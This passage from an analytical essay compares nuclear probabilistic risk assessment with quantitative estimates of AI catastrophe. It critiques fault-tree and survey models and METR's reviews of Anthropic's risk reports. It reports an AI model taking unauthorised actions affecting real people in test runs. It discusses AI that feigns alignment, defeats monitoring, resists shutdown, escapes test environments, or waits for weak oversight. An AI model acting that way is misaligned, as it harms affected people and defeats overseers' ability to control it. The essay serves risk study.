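That is a very narrow range for this question. Thorstad's and Soares's estimates for Carlsmith's argument differed by a factor of more than three million, while the top of this interval is less than 1.3 times the bottom. The preprint contrasts its interval with a range of 10% to 80% from other experts, and suggests that the modelled barriers and chosen distributions constrain the answer more than some subjective views do.

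However, the fault tree's 23 inputs are subjective. According to the notes on 12 of them, there is "no direct quote" in the literature for the figure or something close to it. The 60% chance that containment fails, for instance, is inferred from role-playing games in which Yudkowsky, pretending to be a confined AI, often persuaded another person to let him out. The notes also cite a survey's 5% median estimate of extinction risk as implying an 18% chance of power-seeking, without showing how the second figure was derived from the first.

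Carlsmith's 80% for incentives to build advanced systems helps support the figure for power-seeking. His 40% for alignment difficulty helps support a 45% chance that alignment techniques fail, which is a different question. The notes also credit him with a figure of about 65% for AI systems resisting shutdown, but neither of his two 65% premises is about shutdown.

The preprint reports that its result agrees with recent expert estimates. This is weak confirmation, because it used some of those estimates to choose its inputs. One is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. The preprint cites this forecast of the overall outcome in support of individual threats and barriers.

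### Where the narrow interval comes from

The simulation draws every input separately, so when some are too high, others are likely to be too low, and the errors partly cancel. Each of the six paths has a standard deviation of about 20% of its average, but the total's is only about 9%. With 24 equally large independent paths, it would be about 4%. An analyst could therefore make the interval as narrow as they liked by dividing the threats more finely, without learning anything about AI.

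Some of the separate draws are for the same barrier. Alignment techniques appear in three paths, limits on computing power in three, international governance in two, and interpretability and monitoring in two. A single run might draw a 37% failure rate for alignment techniques against an AI that improves itself and 53% against one that pretends to be aligned. A barrier could work better against some threats than others, but the preprint gives the same range and much the same reasons each time, so those inputs would share a draw under the nuclear rule.

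A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that correcting the repeated barriers alone would widen the interval by only about a fifth. The larger problem is that different inputs rest on the same few sources. The notes cite Carlsmith for 11 of the 23 inputs, so if Carlsmith is too pessimistic, many of them are too high at once.

The preprint doesn't show how the result would change if the inputs were all too high or all too low, but the ranges in its appendix are enough to calculate this. The last two rows of this table come from that calculation.

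| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control |
| --- | --- |
| Separately, as in the published simulation (90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Together, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of every range | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| Together, from the bottom to the top of every range | 4.3% to 30.1% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the published interval because both are 90% intervals, and the middle row's is more than five times as wide. The published interval is so narrow because it was calculated assuming independence. Perfect correlation is also an extreme assumption, since someone could be too pessimistic about audits and too optimistic about licensing. The right interval for these inputs probably lies between the first two rows, but nobody has the data to say where.

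A sensitivity test in the preprint supports this. Setting the six threat probabilities to their low values, with the barriers unchanged, lowers the total to about 8.2%, and setting them to their high values raises it to about 17.9%. That range is three times as wide as the 90% interval, although the test varies only six of the 23 inputs.

The barriers could also fail together in reality, which would affect the best estimate as well as the interval. For example, an AI that can deceive its developers might defeat both their monitoring and their training methods. On the path where an AI only pretends to be aligned, the three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time. All three fail together 13.5% of the time if they are independent, but could do so up to 45% of the time if they share a cause. If the barriers on every path failed together as often as their probabilities allow, the best guesses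 would total about 38%.

The preprint acknowledges much of this. It lists independent barriers among its assumptions, calls its estimates subjective and warns that the model may underestimate correlated failures. Its abstract attributes the narrow intervals to the model's consistency. But the preprint also describes the intervals as a sign of robustness "under the given assumptions", and a reader who sees only the headline figures would probably think the risk was known to within a couple of percentage points.

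They also report an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if people lose control, and conclude that emergency measures would prevent most of the harm. But their formula multiplies the severity by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the best guesses add up to about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds the scores for six consequences. The result is low mainly because the model treats loss of control as fairly unlikely, so it is not evidence that emergency measures would work afterwards.

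### Mixing forecasters' answers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* is an earlier simulation that uses a chain of premises like Carlsmith's. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people build AI with broadly human-level abilities, and had said an estimate below 3% would be a major change.

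The essay's author surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps between the invention of such an AI and a catastrophe caused by one that was out of control. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%:

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 = 0.187

The author then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, and multiplied the six answers. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 to argue that nobody should be surprised to see no alien civilisations. Many earlier calculations had predicted a large average number of civilisations, but an average can be large even if the most likely number is zero.

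For AI, slightly more than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. One low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer at another step can't offset it, because no probability can exceed 100%. The essay's headline figure, the geometric mean of all the simulations, was 1.6%.

This geometric average is taken over odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The author multiplied the odds from all n simulations, took the nth root and turned the result back into a probability. Readers objected that this is the wrong average for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. If 100 civilisations face a 1% risk and another 100 face a 49% risk, about 50 of the 200 would be destroyed. A civilisation that doesn't know which group it belongs to therefore faces a 25% risk, but the geometric average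 of the odds gives 9%.

The essay's own results support the objection. If 5% of the possibilities carry a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations is about 9.7%, well below the fund's 15% but well above the 3% that the fund had called a major change.

The essay averages 5,000 mixtures of the 42 people's answers rather than each person's estimate for the whole chain. The author partly relied on the case for geometric averages, which is reasonable when combining several people's forecasts of the same event, but few of these mixtures were forecasts anybody had given. The essay got 18.7%, the figure the author set out to correct, by averaging the odds at each step and then multiplying.

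Mixing the answers also removes any correlation between them. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned AI would be hard to stop, but the simulation can pair that person's answer on alignment with an optimist's answer on stopping it. The author admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the loss-of-control fault tree, drawing inputs separately mainly narrowed the interval. Here the answers differ so much that drawing them separately could also change the average considerably, just as mixing the answers of two reviewers who gave 90% and 10% lowered the average from 41% to 25%.

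The author replied that the argument over averages mattered less than the spread of possibilities. Somebody might buy a house in a neighbourhood where the average fire risk is 10% a year, then learn that one careless electrician had wired some of the houses. Those houses have a 50% risk, and the rest have a risk of about 1%. The buyer should find out who wired the house before paying for expensive insurance. The essay therefore recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

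That is sensible advice if research can reduce the uncertainty. The simulated risks, however, combine the opinions of 42 respondents, and their disagreement can't be treated as a list of the ways the world could be. The simulation therefore doesn't establish the essay's conclusion that there is a better-than-even chance of living in a world with a risk below 3%.

### Reporting belief and plausibility

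Both simulations express ignorance as a spread of probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance, and that ignorance is the main problem with AI. Lohn proposes that experts also report belief, which is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

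Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three sides you haven't seen could also have stars. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 1. C is confidence that the catastrophe will happen, N is confidence that it won't, and I is ignorance. Then:

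- belief = C
- plausibility = C + I
- probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can give the same probability with very different levels of ignorance. An expert with C at 0.25, N at 0.75 and no ignorance has a probability, belief and plausibility of 25%. Another, with C at 0.001, N at 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996, also gives a probability of 25%, but has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A government might respond to the second expert by paying for research, but the first expert reports no ignorance for research to reduce.

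Carrying uncertainty through the calculation could clarify some disagreements about AI. Lohn cites a study in which a group of worried forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Mathematically, both groups could have a belief of 0.05% and differ only in how strong they think the evidence against a catastrophe is. Their written arguments suggest that they disagreed about more than that, but a single probability from each group can't show whether they did.

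The proposal also has a difficulty when analysts combine experts' estimates. If one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another is 20% confident, the combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on which combination rule the analyst uses.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
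| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the probability of catastrophe can be anywhere from 0.03 (the belief) to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32 (the plausibility). Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a single value of 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042.

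Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If both are ignorant about the remainder, their combined belief rises to 32%, higher than either expert's own, because the rules treat each opinion as new information. If the experts have just read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different method, which works much like averaging. This is the same problem as the state-of-knowledge correlation, and it is no easier to handle here than in a simulation.

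Lohn accepts that experts may be no better at estimating belief than probability, and that the combination rules can produce paradoxical results. The method is mainly meant to communicate risk more clearly, and asking how strong the evidence is on each side seems worthwhile even if nobody combines the answers. But a minister deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost still needs some way to weigh the possible outcomes, and a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% only describe the state of the evidence.

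The method gives a more candid way to report the loss-of-control fault tree. Lohn suggests that an analyst who considers a source only partly reliable should scale down its confidence both for and against an outcome and count the rest as ignorance. If a reader thought the preprint's median of 12.8% was 30% reliable, the belief in loss of control would be 0.3 × 12.8%, or about 4%. The belief that people will keep control would be 0.3 × 87.2%, or about 26%, so the plausibility of loss of control would be about 74%. The 30% is the reader's opinion, and a reader who trusted the model more would get a narrower range than 4% to 74%.

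## Checking the estimates against experience

Lohn's method requires readers to judge how reliable a model is, and the 30% in the example was only an opinion. A track record would be a better basis. Nuclear power has one, but reactor cores melt so rarely that people who study the same accidents disagree about what to conclude from them.

### Predicted and observed core melts

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. That is also the median of the recent US core damage frequencies that Siu and colleagues collected. By the early 2010s, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number of core melts in that time is:

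15,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.75

The actual number was higher, but counts differ. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five. The total is three if Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as one accident each, and five if the three reactors that melted at Fukushima are counted separately. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents in slightly more than 15,000 reactor-years, which must include at least three others.

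The Poisson distribution describes rare events that happen independently at a steady rate. When the average is 0.75, the chance of at least three accidents is:

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2) = 0.04

| Accidents counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Same, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% | 19% |
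| 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The last column uses the highest of the estimates for the 61 US reactors.

Three is the fairest count for this test, because the formula assumes independent accidents and a single tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima, which should therefore count as one accident. Reactors have run for roughly another 5,000 reactor-years since then without another core melt. Including those years raises the expected number of accidents to 1 and the chance of at least three to 8%, which casts some doubt on WASH-1400's estimate but doesn't refute it. The chance of at least eight is still only about one in 100,000.

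### What the accident record can prove

Raju used Bayesian methods to compare the accident record with the industry's estimates and concluded, with very high confidence, that the estimates are wrong. The conclusion depends on some simplifying assumptions about how accidents are distributed, but Raju found that it held for any reasonable assumption about how safety standards vary over time and between regions. Raju also argues that the debate over nuclear liability shows that the industry has reached the same conclusion. This is weaker evidence, because a company could believe its own figures and still want protection from liability for an accident that could bankrupt it.

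Most other statisticians seem to agree with Raju. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), almost all statistical studies have found that PRA greatly underestimates the risk of accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* finds that PRA underestimates the risk of accidents costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. But these studies draw on many of the same accidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

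Researchers also have to compile the accident record themselves, because the International Atomic Energy Agency rates accidents on a seven-level scale but doesn't publish a historical database of the ratings. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed a list from the literature and found a 14% chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world in any five years. That is about one every 33 years, and only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached level 7. For accidents of level 4 or above, the five-year chance was 67%. The result therefore depends heavily on which accidents are counted, and neither of these categories is the same as core damage.

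Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, object that counting accidents treats all plants as "exchangeable", meaning identical in design and operating conditions. A plant's risk depends heavily on its design and operation. Owners have also made major safety improvements in response to accidents and PRAs.

The choice of plants affects the answer. US plants have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt at a large plant, Three Mile Island. The table adds half an event to the record of core melts, as with the check valves that had never failed.

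| Plants | Core melts | Reactor-years | Average estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
| United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 1,300 |

WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000 is just outside the range for the world. It is inside the range for the United States, but only because that range is based on a single accident and is therefore wide.

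The rate of core melts may also have changed. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on Wellock's history of PRA, reports that the rate of nuclear "events", mostly small failures, fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The essay credits PRA, but operator training and much else changed in the same years. If the rate of core melts fell as much, a count that includes the 1970s and 1980s overstates today's risk.

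Estimates for different plants can still be tested together. If each of 400 reactors has its own estimated core damage frequency, the sum is the expected number of accidents per year, which can be compared with the number that occurred. But most reactors in the historical record had no such estimate at the time. WASH-1400 covered only two reactors in detail, both American.

Siu and colleagues write that PRAs "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a calculation about two dice. Seven is the most likely total, but rolling a twelve doesn't show that the calculation was wrong. After an accident, they recommend comparing its actual causes with those in the model. This is good advice about a single accident, but repeated accidents can be evidence against an estimate, just as three twelves in a row would be a reason to suspect the dice. A regulator would have little use for a core damage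 frequency that no number of accidents could contradict.

Comparing the causes of real accidents with an estimate's assumptions can reveal more than counting the accidents. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that the calculation of core damage frequency treats initiating events as independent of the state of the plant's protections. They weren't independent at Browns Ferry, where the fire that started the emergency also burned the safety systems' cables.

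### Measuring how close a plant came

Too few core melts have occurred to settle the argument, but less serious failures are common. The Lewis committee drew attention to these precursors, and in 1979 the NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme to analyse them.

The analyst enters what happened into the plant's existing PRA. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while anything that worked keeps its usual probability of failing, because it might not work next time. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that a similar event would end in core damage.

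Suppose the imaginary plant loses grid power. The table shows what a precursor analyst would calculate in each case, if the failures are independent.

| What happens next | Share of grid failures | Conditional core damage probability | Share × probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both generators work | 98.01% | 0.00001 | 0.0000098 |
| One generator fails | 1.98% | 0.001 | 0.0000198 |
| Both fail, backup cooling works | 0.009% | 0.1 | 0.000009 |
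| Both fail, backup cooling fails | 0.001% | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0000486 |

In the second case, the core would have been damaged only if the other generator (0.01) and the backup cooling (0.1) had also failed. In the third, it would have taken only one more failure, that of the backup cooling.

Analysts can also assess equipment that was broken when nobody needed it. Suppose an inspector discovers that one generator could not have started at any time in the past 30 days. With one generator out of action, the accident frequency rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 100,000 per year. The extra risk over the 30 days is:

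(0.00003 − 0.0000003) × 30/365 = 0.0000024

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The broken generator would therefore count as a precursor.

An event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985 shows how much can fail without an accident. According to *Your Book Review*, 12 pieces of equipment malfunctioned within 20 minutes. The main and auxiliary pumps supplying water to remove the reactor's heat both stopped, and a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island. Two operators ran down to locked rooms, undid the chains and restarted the auxiliary pumps. A precursor analyst would give the failed equipment a failure probability of 1, so the estimated chance of an accident would depend largely on how likely another crew was to be too slow. Analysts have to estimate that by judgment,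 even though they know this crew succeeded.

Adding up the conditional probabilities from all the precursors and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a core damage frequency that is based more on experience but is too high. At the imaginary plant, the true chance that a grid failure leads to core damage is 0.00001, while the table's total is almost five times that. The analyst counts every failure in full but gives no credit for equipment that worked, and so counts the same risk several times.

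Statisticians can try to correct for this. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate a core damage frequency from precursors, mainly at Western reactors of the second generation, which includes most plants now running. They consider PRA well developed but weak at establishing the overall level of risk, so they recommend combining it with statistical experience. Analysts who lack a plant's own PRA can use a generic model, as *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) does, but they lose some of the plant-specific detail that Siu and colleagues consider important.

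Precursor analysis uses the plant's own model, so it is only a partly independent check. If the model omits a route to core damage, the calculation will too. But the event itself may reveal the omission. For example, a cable fire could have shown an analyst that two safety systems assumed to be separate were not.

### When two teams analyse the same plant

Another way to test a method is to give the same problem to two teams. This happens routinely in the United States. When an inspector finds a fault, the plant's owner and the NRC may each calculate how much it raised the risk of core damage. Devanney, a fierce critic of PRA, reports that the two answers often differ.

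The difference matters in practice because the NRC gives each finding a colour, from green through white and yellow to red, and each step up generally represents ten times more risk. The 30-day generator fault has a calculated risk of 2.4 in a million, which would make it white. But the NRC might suspect that whatever broke the first generator could also have broken the second. With a beta factor of 0.05, the chance that the second fails too rises from 0.01 to 0.059, and the finding's risk rises to about 14 in a million, which would make it yellow. The two teams would reach different results even though they agreed about every recorded failure, and the owner would have an obvious reason to prefer white.

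In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked teams from several countries to analyse the same reactor systems and compared the results. The teams drew different fault trees and used different data. Their estimates for operator errors varied widely even when they used the same method.

Some PRAs rely on expert opinion, and experts' guesses about an event that has never happened can differ by a factor of 1,000 or more. Devanney argues that an analyst can therefore get almost any answer by choosing the right experts. That objection is fair for an input such as the frequency of a huge pipe break, but much weaker for one based on 61,363 diesel starts. Two teams that disagree about a reactor can also compare their fault trees and find the gate or number responsible. In the generator example, they would disagree only about whether the fault could have affected both machines,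 and a mechanic might be able to settle that.

### AI models without outcomes

In most fields, analysts test a risk model against past events. A model of flood risk, for instance, should roughly match the flood records. In their report on the expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues write that analysts can't yet test AI risk models this way, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and nobody has documented the near misses well. Waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the models' purpose, which is to help people avoid them.

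Past data are hard to use even for computer crime. Sources report very different amounts of damage from attacks, and the usual records of software vulnerabilities don't show whether an attacker used AI. As more criminals use AI, it will also get harder to find out how they would have performed without it.

The workshop's participants proposed several partial checks. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, which means varying one input to see how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters less. A related check uses Shapley values, which give each input a share of the result by averaging its effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the inputs rank in roughly the same order across different experts' answers, the model is at least coherent.

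Carlsmith's chain does badly on the second check. In a product of probabilities, the premise with the lowest probability lowers the total most. For Thorstad and Kokotajlo that premise is alignment difficulty, for Wallace it is feasibility, for the anonymous reviewer it is high-impact failure, and for the superforecasters it is disempowerment. The reviewers therefore disagree about which premise matters most as well as about the final estimate. But agreement wouldn't have shown that the chain was right, because people can share a mistake.

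Another option is to compare several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models with very different estimates of damage may still rank safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Agreement between models is more convincing if different people built them from different evidence. Two models built on inputs from Carlsmith would probably agree for that reason alone.

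The most promising check is to test one part of a model against an experiment. For example, Murray and colleagues' two groups of experts estimated the chance that criminals with the same AI help would get malware to work. The first group put it at 55% to 60%, and the second at 33%. An uplift study could help settle this disagreement. Suppose 14 of 40 teams in the study (35%) succeeded. If the true chance were 60%, a result that low would occur only about 0.1% of the time. It would be strong evidence against the first group's estimate, unless the group's members could show that the teams were unlike real criminals.

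Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the assumption behind each input and the evidence for it. Analysts would then know which inputs to revisit when a more capable AI model appeared or someone reported a new kind of attack. This can keep a risk model current, but it can't show that the original figures were right.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When nobody can check an estimate against outcomes, an outsider can still examine the argument for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its AI models is low. It makes eight main claims, most of them in words such as "unlikely" and "low". One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.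 A third is that the report's list of threats is sufficient, the kind of claim the Lewis committee found so hard to establish for reactors.

Readers have to assign numbers to these words before they can combine them. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 10% and "somewhat likely" means 50% to 75%, the chance that hidden misalignment exists and nobody prevents the catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.25% to 5%. That range is wide enough that a regulator might find the risk acceptable at one end and alarming at the other.

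METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

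They were much less satisfied with the argument itself, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or stopped publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The Lewis committee spent more than a year on WASH-1400 and could work through its published fault trees. METR had no fault tree to recalculate, so its agreement is a second judgment about the risk.

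Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily help the public. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of the August report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

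In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Auditors need definite claims to check, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others could clearly verify or falsify. The companies do publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

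### What an AI precursor analysis would need

AI developers already have incidents that look like precursors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%). By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records found only the four known incidents, or fewer than one per 100 million.

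The first rate is more than 20 million times the second, but the two rates measure different things. In the 43 runs, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and a hacking task. Most of the 481 million records probably involved no opportunity to do anything comparable. To calculate a useful rate, an analyst would need to count the opportunities, as reactor analysts count the times a generator had to start.

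The larger gap is the lack of a model that says how many further failures stood between an incident and a catastrophe. The loss-of-control fault tree shows why an existing model won't do. On its path for an AI that only pretends to be aligned, three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time. Suppose a developer caught a model pretending, after it had already passed a safety audit. Following the nuclear procedure, an analyst would treat the threat and the first barrier's failure as certain. The chance of losing control would then be:

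0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%

Few people would believe that every such incident comes this close. The preprint gives probabilities that something will happen by 2070, whereas grid failures recur, and each one tests the plant's defences again. Carlsmith's premises have the same limitation. One incident can be evidence that alignment is difficult, but it can't make that premise true the way a broken generator makes a basic event true.

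A usable model would have to start with a recurring event, such as an AI agent attempting an unauthorised action. It would then need the chances that the agent gets out of its test environment, that monitors miss it, that people stop it too late, and that the damage spreads beyond repair. Developers could estimate the first two by planting test cases, and practice drills might help with the third. The estimates would have to allow for an agent that waits until monitoring is weak. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether the damage would spread beyond repair.

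That last step matters a lot if Jurkovic and colleagues are right that limited capability is the main reason the risk was low. Suppose an escaped model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and its more capable successor had a one-in-1,000 chance. The same escape by the successor would be a thousand times more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if the test environment and monitoring hadn't changed. An analyst would have to recalculate the risk from old incidents for each new model, and would still need a source for the one-in-a-million figure.
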